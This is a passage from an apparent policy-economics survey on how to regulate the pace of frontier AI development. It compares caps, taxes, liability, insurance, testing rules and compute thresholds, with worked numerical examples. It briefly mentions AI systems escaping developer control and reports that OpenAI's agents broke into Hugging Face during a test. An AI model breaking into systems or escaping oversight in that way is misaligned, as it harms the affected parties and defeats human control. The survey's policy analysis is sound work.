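So far we have assumed that the planner knows the size of the danger. If it doesn't, waiting may be worthwhile because the planner can learn more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have switched by then will be unable to go back. For example, if AI tutors turned out to harm learning, schools might be unable to get rid of them.

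A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves disastrous. Each year without a disaster reduces this expected loss by making it less likely that there will ever be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and assume that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent. The sectors with the least potential for harm should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

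In a numerical example, a disaster costs each affected sector between one and five times its output, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot go back. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth in a new technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the damage from misuse would be larger than the technology's own output. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also makes the potential disaster grow faster. Faster growth also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's value, because more of that value lies in the distant future. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth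 is a reason to adopt sooner.

These results depend on society learning just as much about the danger if it adopts AI more slowly. Gans (2024) also studies how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gans finds that learning about harms by using the technology generally favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society could learn something from trying AI in a few sectors, but leave the question to future work.

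Their model is a better guide to how quickly hospitals or banks should adopt AI than to how quickly developers should train stronger systems. In the model, a decade without disaster is good evidence of safety because the technology's dangers are present from the start. Frontier developers build a new system every few months, so a safe year with the current one is much weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

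### Whose future counts

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who are already alive, a deliberately narrower view than most work on existential risk takes. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

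Suppose people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 with it because their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Bostrom doesn't claim that society should accept such risks, and he stresses that his paper leaves out other important factors, including the interests of future generations.

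Bostrom's analysis of when to launch, if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime, is more useful to a regulator. On Bostrom's assumptions, about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as another year of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

A planner who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would give no weight to the people who die while waiting. The drawback of delay would be the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, ends civilisation first. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on this view if they made extinction less likely.

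The table compares the two planners, who both start from a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times in the middle column. The other figures come from applying the same reasoning, with an invented 0.1 percent chance each year that something else ends civilisation.

| Yearly fall in the risk from safety research | Counting only existing people | Counting only humanity's survival |
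|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years, launch at 3.4% risk | Wait 7 years, launch at 0.14% risk |
| 10% | Wait 8 months, launch at 19% risk | Wait 29 years, launch at 0.9% risk |

The two planners would launch a few years apart if safety research is productive, but decades apart if it is slow. In the slow case, the risk they accept at launch also differs by a factor of 20. Two regulators with the same evidence could therefore set very different caps because they disagree about ethics.

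Existing people would disagree too. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Jones makes a similar point about income, since an extra dollar is worth more to people who have little. In Bostrom's basic model, people who discount the future more generally want to wait longer, because they care less about gaining centuries of life and more about surviving the next few years. A discount rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the 8-month wait in the table to 2.6 years.

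Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system with the relevant abilities, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that stage for some months or a few years before deploying the system widely. In some, it is also worth speeding up development beforehand. If he is right, a cap that slows development evenly would impose much of the delay at the wrong time.

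When the model includes safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a single date in advance. A cap could work the same way, loosening as favourable evidence comes in.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, does not accept the narrower view as a starting point for policy. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

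### When the expected loss has no limit

All these calculations assume that the expected loss from a catastrophe is finite. Weitzman argued in 2009 that for climate change it might be infinite. People have little data on extreme warming, so they can't rule out very bad outcomes, and the probability of these outcomes may fall only slowly as they get worse, which statisticians call a heavy tail.

Suppose a disaster could reduce consumption to a tenth of today's level, a hundredth, a thousandth and so on, with each step a tenth as likely as the one before. If γ is 2, each step is also about ten times as bad, so every step adds about the same amount to the expected loss. Because there is no last step, the total is infinite. A planner who took this literally would give up almost anything to make the disaster slightly less likely, and the best pace for a dangerous technology would be close to zero.

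William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. He argued that a society with such preferences would also spend nearly everything it had to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, which no society does.

Jones's models avoid this problem because he gives death a utility of zero, so the most a person can lose is the rest of their life, which has a finite value. But the problem comes back if the planner counts every future generation and doesn't discount. Jones finds that, unless AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk then falls to zero even if AI would make everyone infinitely rich. Nordhaus's reply is persuasive for losses to people alive today, but much less so for a loss that grows with the number of future generations.

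### Setting a threshold instead

No regulator can calculate the optimum when the answer changes completely depending on whether the hazard is 1 or 2 percent, or whether γ is 1 or 2. In practice, regulators of dangerous industries often choose a level of risk they consider acceptable and require companies to stay below it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator considers the annual risk of death to a member of the public from each plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

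By this standard, the proposed ceilings for AI are very loose. The AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month would allow each company about an 11 percent risk over a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk from a single company would be more than 1,000 times what the British regulator considers unacceptable from a nuclear plant. If the danger is close to what the AI Futures Project believes, applying the nuclear limit to AI would in effect ban frontier development. Society might still prefer the looser ceiling because AI could bring much larger benefits than another power station, and a threshold from another industry can't settle whether those benefits justify the extra risk.

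A threshold does have practical advantages. Koessler and colleagues argue that it can bring a company's decisions closer to what society cares about and make sure that somebody acts on a worrying risk estimate. A company that has just spent billions of dollars on a new system will be tempted to decide that its risk is acceptable, which is harder to do if someone has already written down the limit. A threshold also leaves companies free to find better safety measures, whereas a rule prescribing particular measures might lock in poor ones.

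The main argument against thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, and companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that companies use the thresholds to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

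Someone must still choose the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so, since the choice involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much safety measures may cost and how to treat uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about all of these, so the choice is partly political.

The planner's calculation can still help show which mistakes are worse. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the regulator doesn't know whether the future is worth $500 trillion or $5,000 trillion. If it assumes the higher value and is wrong, development is too slow and society loses about $3.3 trillion over the year. If it assumes the lower value and is wrong, the expected loss is about $18 trillion. If both values are equally likely, the best pace is 15 percent of full speed, much closer to the 9 percent that suits the higher value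 than to the 50 percent that suits the lower one. On these numbers, a regulator in doubt should choose a fairly strict threshold.

Another approach is to decide first how much society is willing to give up, and then to make development as safe as possible within that limit. Gan does this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. His regulator allows customers to lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period, and allows no capability milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. Moving compute from customers to safety research within these limits, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The regulator doesn't have to put a value on the future to follow this rule, but it does have to defend the 11.5 percent limit, which might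 be hard if the remaining risk is still 51 percent.

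## When a cap does better than a tax or liability

Once a regulator has decided how much risk to accept, it needs a rule that brings developers to that level. It could cap the scale or pace of development, tax it, or hold developers liable for any harm it causes. The choice depends on what the regulator doesn't know and on which mistakes would do the most harm.

### Weitzman's comparison

Weitzman's 1974 result concerns a regulator that must set its rule before anyone knows what restraint will cost. Suppose a regulator thinks the best delay for a developer's next system is six months, because it expects a further month to cost the developer $15 billion and to make everyone else safer by an amount worth the same.

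The regulator can require a six-month delay, or it can charge the developer $15 billion for every month the delay falls short of a year. Under the charge, the developer will keep waiting as long as another month costs it less than $15 billion. If the regulator's forecast is right, both rules produce a six-month delay.

Now suppose delay costs $2 billion a month more than the regulator expected. The developer still waits six months under the cap and bears the extra cost, but it launches sooner under the fee. If each month of delay costs $1 billion more than the month before, the fee leads it to launch after four months, when the cost of another month reaches $15 billion.

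Launching two months sooner saves the developer $32 billion, but society gains only if the lost safety is worth less than that. If each month of delay is worth only $0.2 billion less than the one before, the lost safety is worth $30.4 billion, and society is $1.6 billion better off with the fee. If each month is worth $5 billion less than the one before, the lost safety is worth $40 billion, and society is $8 billion worse off.

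Weitzman's formula generalises this. Let θ be the amount by which the cost of another month differs from the forecast, with mean zero and variance σ². C″ is how fast the cost of another month rises as the delay gets longer, and B″ is how fast the benefit of another month changes. B″ is negative because each extra month adds less safety than the one before.

1. Under the fee, the developer changes its delay by −θ/C″ months, which brings the cost of another month back to the level of the fee.
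2. If the benefit of another month were constant, this adjustment would make society better off by θ²/(2C″).
3. Because the benefit is not constant, the adjustment also changes society's gain by B″θ²/(2C″²), which is a loss.

Adding the two effects and averaging over θ gives the advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

With C″ = 1 and B″ = −5, Δ is −2σ², so the cap is better. With B″ = −0.2, Δ is 0.4σ², so the fee is better. If costs are equally likely to be $2 billion a month above or below the forecast, σ² is 4, and the two values of Δ are the $8 billion loss and $1.6 billion gain in the example.

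The formula assumes that surprises about the cost of restraint are unrelated to surprises about its benefit, but for AI they may well be correlated. A system that turns out more capable than expected is probably more dangerous, and delaying it also loses the developer more revenue. The developer would then respond to a fee by waiting less when waiting mattered more. Allowing for this means subtracting from Δ the covariance of the two surprises divided by C″. If every $2 billion rise in the cost of a month's delay comes with a $1 billion rise in its benefit, the covariance is 2, and the fee's $1.6 billion advantage becomes a $0.4 billion disadvantage.

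*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) describes two common criticisms of Weitzman's approach: it requires the regulator to know a lot, and it compares only the simplest kinds of rule. Kaplow and Shavell argued in 2002 that a tax whose rate varies with the amount of the activity can beat a cap. In the example with B″ = −5, the rate would be $15 billion a month when the delay was just short of six months, $20 billion a month when it was down to five, and higher still for shorter delays, always matching the value of the lost safety. If costs rose by $2 billion, the developer would shorten its delay by only about ten days. The gain over the cap would be about $0.3 billion, which is small given that the regulator would have to know the whole curve of harm rather than pick one number.

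### Harm that rises past a threshold

A bridge can carry lorries safely up to a certain weight and may collapse above it. Engineers set a weight limit instead of charging a toll per tonne, because a single driver willing to pay the toll for an overweight lorry could bring the bridge down. In Weitzman's terms, the marginal benefit of restraint changes steeply near the threshold, so B″ is large and negative and a cap does better than a tax.

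AI may have thresholds like this. A system that is almost able to escape its developer's control might do little harm, while a slightly more capable one could do an enormous amount. But nobody knows where the threshold for AI is, whereas engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between levels 5 and 15 on some scale of capability. Each extra level in that range then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of crossing the threshold, or $100 billion in expected damage. A sudden jump in damage at a known threshold is a reason to prefer a cap, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies makes expected damage rise in a straight line. B″ is therefore zero, and under Weitzman's formula a fee of $100 billion per level does better than a cap.

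How much this weakens the argument for a cap depends on the kind of uncertainty and the size of the catastrophe. If the regulator is fairly sure that the threshold is between 9 and 11, expected damage still rises steeply there. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the fee becomes $10 trillion per level, which no developer could pay, so the fee would work as a ban.

### Not knowing what the developer will learn

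Weitzman's regulator knows how likely different costs are, but an AI regulator may not even know what developers will learn about their own systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, therefore look for the rule with the best worst-case guarantee, the one that leaves the regulator best off if the developer learns in the most harmful way possible.

In the model, a single developer advances a technology and can't reverse any step. Along the way, it may privately learn whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The regulator knows the odds at the start, but not what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. For any given odds, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would want it to, perhaps because it doesn't bear all the harm. The regulator can set any charge based on how far the developer goes.

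The best guarantee comes from a fixed tax for taking part, no further tax up to a hard quota, and a ban on going beyond it. The regulator sets the quota to maximise the sum of its own and the developer's expected payoffs, given the initial odds. The fixed tax equals what the developer expects to gain by reaching the quota without learning anything.

A tax on each level can go badly wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer gains $1 billion per level if its technology is safe and loses $1 billion per level if it is unsafe. Unsafe technology also costs other people $1 billion times the square of the level, or $100 billion at level 10. The developer is 60 percent sure that the technology is safe, so it expects to gain $0.2 billion per level. A tax of $0.3 billion per level will therefore stop it from starting.

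Then the technology passes a test that catches some kinds of danger, and the developer becomes 66 percent sure that it is safe. The developer now expects to gain $0.32 billion per level before tax, slightly more than the tax, so it goes to level 10, the highest possible. Its total expected gain before tax is $3.2 billion, while everyone else's expected loss is $34 billion.

Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for when a developer has become confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would stop. They find that under a steady tax, the most harm typically occurs when bad news might arrive at any time but doesn't, and the developer's confidence grows just fast enough for it to continue. This is a natural pattern for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because years without a disaster make everyone more confident.

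If the regulator in the example counts the developer's gains and losses as well as everyone else's, the rule sets the quota at half a level and the fixed tax at $0.1 billion. After passing the test, the developer goes to half a level and stops. The expected damage to other people is then less than $0.1 billion.

The guarantee holds because the developer can stop early without paying any more tax. If bad news makes the developer want to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too, so stopping early never leaves the regulator worse off than continuing to the quota would. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing and continues to the quota, an outcome the regulator can work out in advance. No other rule can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing under that rule either.

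The fixed tax is less useful for AI than the quota because tax revenue can't make up for a catastrophe. If the regulator cares little about revenue, the best quota moves towards the level it would choose for society alone, which is a quarter of a level in the example.

The guarantee is expensive when the worst case doesn't happen. If the developer finds proof that its technology is safe, going to level 10 would be worth $10 billion, but the quota of half a level limits the gain to $0.5 billion. The regulator can't relax the quota because the developer says it has proof, since a developer that was only weakly optimistic would say the same.

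When the regulator is also learning, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive quota, a cap that the regulator loosens or tightens as its own beliefs change, regardless of what the developer claims. A regulator with enough expertise to check the proof could therefore recover most of the $9.5 billion. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could help if the evaluators report their findings to the regulator.

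### Speed limits

A quota on how far developers may scale a technology makes no allowance for people understanding it better next year. Acemoglu and Lensman study learning that comes with time, while Gans studies learning that comes from using the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both in one model. A developer chooses how much to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. The regulator learns along the way, and the developer learns at least as much.

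Suppose a new system will bring $10 billion a year if it is safe, but there is a 10 percent chance that releasing it will do $200 billion of irreversible damage. A year of study would show whether it is safe. Waiting that year gives up $9 billion in expected benefits and avoids $20 billion in expected damage, so society should wait. A developer that collects all the benefits but bears only a fifth of the damage would give up the same $9 billion to avoid $4 billion in expected losses, so it releases the system now.

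Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out how fast it would go if it ran the project itself, using only what it knows. It then forbids the developer to go faster, and updates the limit as it learns. It does not tax development below the limit.

The reasoning is similar to that for the quota. If the developer goes slower than the limit, it has either learned something worrying or expects to learn something soon that makes waiting worthwhile. This caution also benefits the regulator, which has relatively more to lose from a dangerous technology. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, at worst it follows the path the regulator would have chosen anyway.

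Many rules do equally well in the worst case, so Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask which of them a regulator would stick to. Suppose a regulator promises to pay a developer next year for holding back this year. When next year comes, the regulator may prefer to keep the money, and a developer that expects this won't hold back. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. This matters for AI because the law will need frequent revision and developers will try to guess how it will change.

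The result also holds if people can make the technology safer over time, for example through safety research. The regulator then has to account for this when it works out its preferred path.

If the developer in the example already knows that its system is safe, the limit still makes it wait a year, and society loses $10 billion. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't think caution is always worthwhile. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause now seemed premature, because stronger systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a lot.

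Both models assume that the developer is always at least as keen to proceed as the regulator. In the speed limit model, this means that the developer's share of the benefits is at least as large as its share of the losses. As we saw earlier, a developer that captures few of the benefits of its AI may not meet this condition unless the catastrophe is much larger than the company's value. If the condition isn't met, the developer may hold back when society would want it to go ahead, and a speed limit can't correct that. The case for a speed limit is therefore strongest for the largest catastrophes.

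### Not knowing who does the harm

Kang considers a different gap in the regulator's knowledge. The regulator knows how much people want a product and how much harm the average user does per unit, but not which users do the most harm per unit. The regulator can charge any price for any quantity, and it judges each pricing rule by its worst case.

Suppose four companies use 10, 20, 30 and 100 units of computing power, and their harm per unit, averaged across the four companies, is $1 billion. If all four are equally harmful per unit, the total harm is $160 billion. In the worst case, the largest company causes all the harm, at $4 billion per unit, and the total is $400 billion. A tax that made every company cut back by a tenth would lower the worst case only to $360 billion. A cap of 30 units per company would lower it to $120 billion without affecting the three smaller companies.

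In general, the worst-case harm depends only on the largest quantity anyone uses. Taxing smaller users would distort their choices without reducing the worst-case harm. Kang therefore finds that the best rule is a cap with no tax below it.

If the regulator knows that those who want the product most tend to do less harm per unit, the best rule changes from a cap to a uniform tax equal to the average harm, because the worst case is then that everyone does equal harm per unit. A cap is still best if those who want it most tend to do more harm.

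For AI, it isn't obvious which of these is true. Developers with the most computing power build the most capable systems, which are probably more dangerous, but they may also have the best safety teams and the most to lose. If a regulator can't tell which effect is stronger, Kang's argument supports a ceiling. However, his model fits a market with many small users better than an industry with a few frontier developers. His main model also assumes that each user's harm is proportional to how much it uses.

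A ceiling has a drawback here too. If the four companies are in fact equally harmful, a tax of $1 billion per unit would be ideal, because each company would keep only the units worth more to it than the harm they did. The ceiling takes 70 units from the largest company, however valuable they are, and leaves the others free to use units that do more harm than good.

Kang also applies worst-case reasoning to the kind of uncertainty Weitzman studied, and again finds that a quantity control is better, even when the regulator can use any payment schedule. The choice between a cap and a tax may therefore depend on whether the regulator wants to do well on average or avoid the worst outcome. There is a good argument for avoiding the worst outcome when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe.

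### Taxes, liability and insurance

We can compare the alternatives using the earlier example of the developer worth $0.8 trillion that turned down a $20 billion safety measure. Suppose the measure would reduce the chance of a $5 trillion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, making it worth $50 billion to society. The table shows how much the decision-makers would gain from the measure under each rule.

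| Rule | Gain from the safety measure | Is it worth $20 billion to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $8 billion | No |
| Shared residual liability among three such developers | $24 billion in total | Yes, if they can agree to pay for it together |
| Compulsory insurance with $2 trillion of cover | $28 billion | Yes, if the premium reflects the risk |
| Tax in advance on the damage the developer couldn't pay for | $50 billion | Yes |
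| Cap of 1 percent on the chance of an accident | Permission to proceed | Yes, if proceeding is worth more than $20 billion |

**Taxes in advance.** At a 2 percent risk, a tax equal to the developer's expected unpaid damage is 2 percent of $4.2 trillion, or $84 billion. The safety measure halves this tax and also saves the developer $8 billion in expected liability. The developer pays for the risk in advance, so it doesn't matter that the developer couldn't pay for an accident.

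A regulator must estimate a risk in order to tax it. For a $100 trillion catastrophe with a 2 percent chance, the tax should be almost $2 trillion, which is more than the developer is worth. If the regulator thinks the chance is 0.2 percent, the tax will be a tenth of what it should be. A cap on risk depends on the same estimate. A tax on something easier to measure, such as computing power, would give the developer a reason to build less but no reason to adopt safety measures.

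**Strict liability.** A developer under strict liability pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Nobody has to estimate the risk in advance, because a court can measure the damage afterwards. This is a big advantage over taxes and caps when the developer can pay for the accident. In larger accidents the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages, so its incentive to take care stops growing once the harm reaches $8 billion.

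Liability can still make a cap work better. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that payments after the fact, if subject to an upper limit, narrow the gap between what the developer and the regulator want without closing it. A quota can then address the remaining gap.

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, other developers pay whatever the one at fault cannot. If three developers are worth $0.8 trillion each, the industry could lose $2.4 trillion in the accident, so a one-percentage-point reduction in its probability is worth $24 billion to them together. Each developer therefore has a reason to watch the others and help pay for their safety measures.

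The other developers also need some way to get the developer at risk to take the measure. It still gains only $8 billion from the measure itself, so they would have to contribute at least $12 billion or threaten it. They might not find out about the danger in time, since rivals keep much of their research secret. Even the whole industry could pay for less than half of the damage in this example.

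Under compulsory insurance with $2 trillion of cover, an insurer that noticed the safety measure could cut the developer's premium by $20 billion, in addition to the $8 billion the developer would save on its own account. An insurer that didn't notice would charge the same premium either way. Insurance could then make things worse, because a company that no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

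*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge riskier ones more, refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking that helps companies avoid liability without making anyone safer. Trout concludes that insurance is especially promising for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to discourage these.

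For frontier AI, Trout recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he notes that it didn't fund the research.

A mutual insurer would give developers much the same reason to monitor one another as shared residual liability would, and it would have staff and contracts for doing so. If the law required insurance for every frontier system, an insurer could stop a project by refusing to cover it. The insurer would then be setting its own cap, and it would face the same uncertainty about the danger as a regulator.

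Under the cap, the developer adopts the measure because it can't go ahead otherwise. It would do the same if the measure cost $70 billion and society gained only $50 billion from it, as long as the system was worth more than $70 billion. Weitzman identified this weakness.

### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare several of these rules in one model. A developer chooses how novel to make its AI, and the more novel it is, the more uncertain its side effects are. The side effects harm the developer too, but it ignores the harm to the N households in the economy.

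If nobody can test the AI before an irreversible release, a cap on novelty is enough. The regulator sets the cap at the socially optimal level, and the developer goes up to it.

A cap on novelty is not enough when the developer can first release the AI to a few users, find out how harmful it is, and then decide whether to release it to everyone. The developer tests too rarely, because it skips the test whenever the expected harm to itself is smaller than the benefit. A planner would skip the test only if that harm were less than 1/(N + 1) of the benefit. After a test, the developer also releases some systems that a planner would withdraw.

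With testing, the cap can even be too strict. A planner that tests carefully and withdraws harmful systems can try more novel ones, and Guerreiro and colleagues find cases in which the planner would choose more novelty than an unregulated developer would.

Requiring a regulator's approval before release doesn't solve the problem either. The regulator blocks the worst systems, but the developer still ignores most of the harm from the ones it approves, so the developer aims for too much novelty. Unlimited liability leads to the social optimum because the developer then pays for all the harm.

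Limited liability works well once a test has shown how much harm a system would do. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion and the developer can't be made to pay more than it earns. If the test shows $4 billion of harm to other people, the developer pays for all of it and still makes a profit. If the test shows $50 billion of harm, the developer withdraws the system, because it would otherwise lose all its revenue and suffer from the side effects.

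Before the test, the same limit is harmful because it leads the developer to release the system untested. If there is a 10 percent chance of $200 billion in harm, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that requiring testing and holding developers liable for any harm that follows produces the social optimum whenever testing is worthwhile, even if that liability is limited. When testing isn't worthwhile, the only loss is a short delay.

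This is an attractive rule for ordinary harms such as fraud or misinformation. It is harder to apply to catastrophes, because the model assumes that a test on a tiny group reveals all the harm while causing almost none. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and a developer can't withdraw a system that has already escaped its control. The more dangerous the test might be, the more the problem resembles the version of the model without testing, in which the cap was enough.

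### Combining caps and prices

A regulator can combine a cap with a price by letting developers exceed the cap for a fee, which limits how expensive the cap can become. In the delay example with B″ = −5, suppose the developer must wait six months but may pay $25 billion for each month it skips. If delay costs $2 billion a month more than expected, another month costs the developer $17 billion, which is less than the fee, so it waits the full six months.

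If delay costs $12 billion a month more than expected, perhaps because the system could stop a pandemic, the developer pays the fee to shorten the delay by two months. This saves $52 billion in delay costs and gives up safety worth $40 billion. A strict cap would have prevented this net gain of $12 billion. The developer also has to pay the fee before launch, so it can't avoid paying by going bankrupt.

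Kang's analysis leads to a similar rule when the regulator knows the minimum and maximum harm a unit could do. He studies activities that benefit others, where the best policy is a large subsidy up to some quantity and a smaller one beyond it. For a harmful activity, the same reasoning gives a low tax up to some quantity and a high tax beyond it. As the maximum harm increases, the high tax becomes a ban.

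Selling exemptions from a cap is a bad idea when the next step might be irreversible. A regulator could instead charge a fee in the range where mistakes are survivable and set an absolute ceiling on development above that range. The fee would adjust to the developer's costs, and the ceiling would protect against a fee that was too low.

Tradable permits fix the total amount of an activity and let companies decide among themselves who does it. Suppose two developers each run a hazard of 0.012 a month, and the regulator issues permits for a total of 0.02, half to each. Without trading, each must cut its hazard by 0.002, which would cost the first developer $1 billion and the second $4 billion. If they can trade, the first might cut its hazard by 0.004 for $2.5 billion and sell its spare permits to the second for $3 billion. Total hazard is still 0.02, both developers are better off, and the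 combined cost falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. The regulator doesn't need to know either developer's costs.

The permit price would also show the regulator how expensive its limit was. The regulator could use this when deciding whether to change the limit, but the price wouldn't show whether the limit was safe.

Trading hazard permits works because a unit of hazard is equally dangerous whoever holds it. Permits for computing power would be easier to check, but total danger would rise if a careful developer sold them to a careless one. To prevent this, a buyer whose systems were twice as dangerous per unit of computing power would need to buy two permits for each unit it used. Even between equally careful developers, trading could let one collect enough permits to build a system far more dangerous than either could have built with its own permits. A regulator that issued permits for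 computing power would therefore also need a separate cap on each developer.

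## What can be capped: compute, capability, pace or hazard

A cap works best on something that regulators can measure and that closely tracks danger, as a speed limit does on a road. Nothing in AI development meets both conditions as well as speed does. Regulators can measure the computing power a developer uses, but it is only loosely related to danger. Nobody can directly measure the hazard rate, which is the danger itself. Other candidates for a cap, such as capability and the pace of research, fall between these two on both conditions.

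### Thresholds and caps

Most laws that use computing power as a measure set a threshold above which developers take on extra duties but may continue development. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends using such a threshold only as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A few proposals would instead cap computing power by forbidding development above a threshold, including one in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an essay on how governments could stop companies from building superintelligence.

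The table compares some of these rules. It gives training compute in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer has extra duties, such as testing and incident monitoring | In force |
| U.S. Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The developer must report to the government | President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
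| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, and $100 million in computing costs | The developer must write a safety plan and take reasonable care | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | Development must pause | In committee |
| Keep the Future Human's proposal | 10^27 | Nobody may build or run the model | A proposal only |

The fourth rule, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would pause development of systems above 10^25 operations, the same threshold that triggers extra duties in Europe. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above that size until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The department would adjust the threshold every year. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in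 the US* reports that companies would need the department's permission to develop such systems after the pause.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, place duties on developers but don't cap what they build. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often combine a high compute threshold with a cost or revenue test. The EU's compute threshold is lower, and its regulators can also designate models below it that they consider risky.

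A threshold that triggers testing can be cruder than a cap, because mistakenly catching a harmless model leads only to some unnecessary testing, whereas a cap would deprive people of the model. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that a compute threshold should not determine high-stakes decisions, since compute is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is.

The United States has no binding cap so far. An executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the president has bristled at anything that might slow the industry. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what kind of AI law the party will pursue.

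### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to measure. A developer can estimate it before a training run starts, and outsiders can verify it, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. A regulator would also have few runs to watch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can train frontier models, and that each does one or two such runs a year.

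People can still disagree about what a compute count should include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had improved the model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and the reported figure left out the cost of the teacher. A cap that left out the teacher's compute would let a developer shift much of its compute into the teacher.

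Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to make a model, including compute for teacher models, computer-generated training data and discarded versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out the discarded versions.

The proposal would exempt two kinds of compute from a developer's allowance. A developer would not have to count the compute behind models that others give away, although it might have to count one it had released itself in the previous six months. It could also leave out compute for work that only reduces risk, such as testing for national security dangers, if it could justify this to an auditor. Without the second exemption, safety work would use up part of the allowance.

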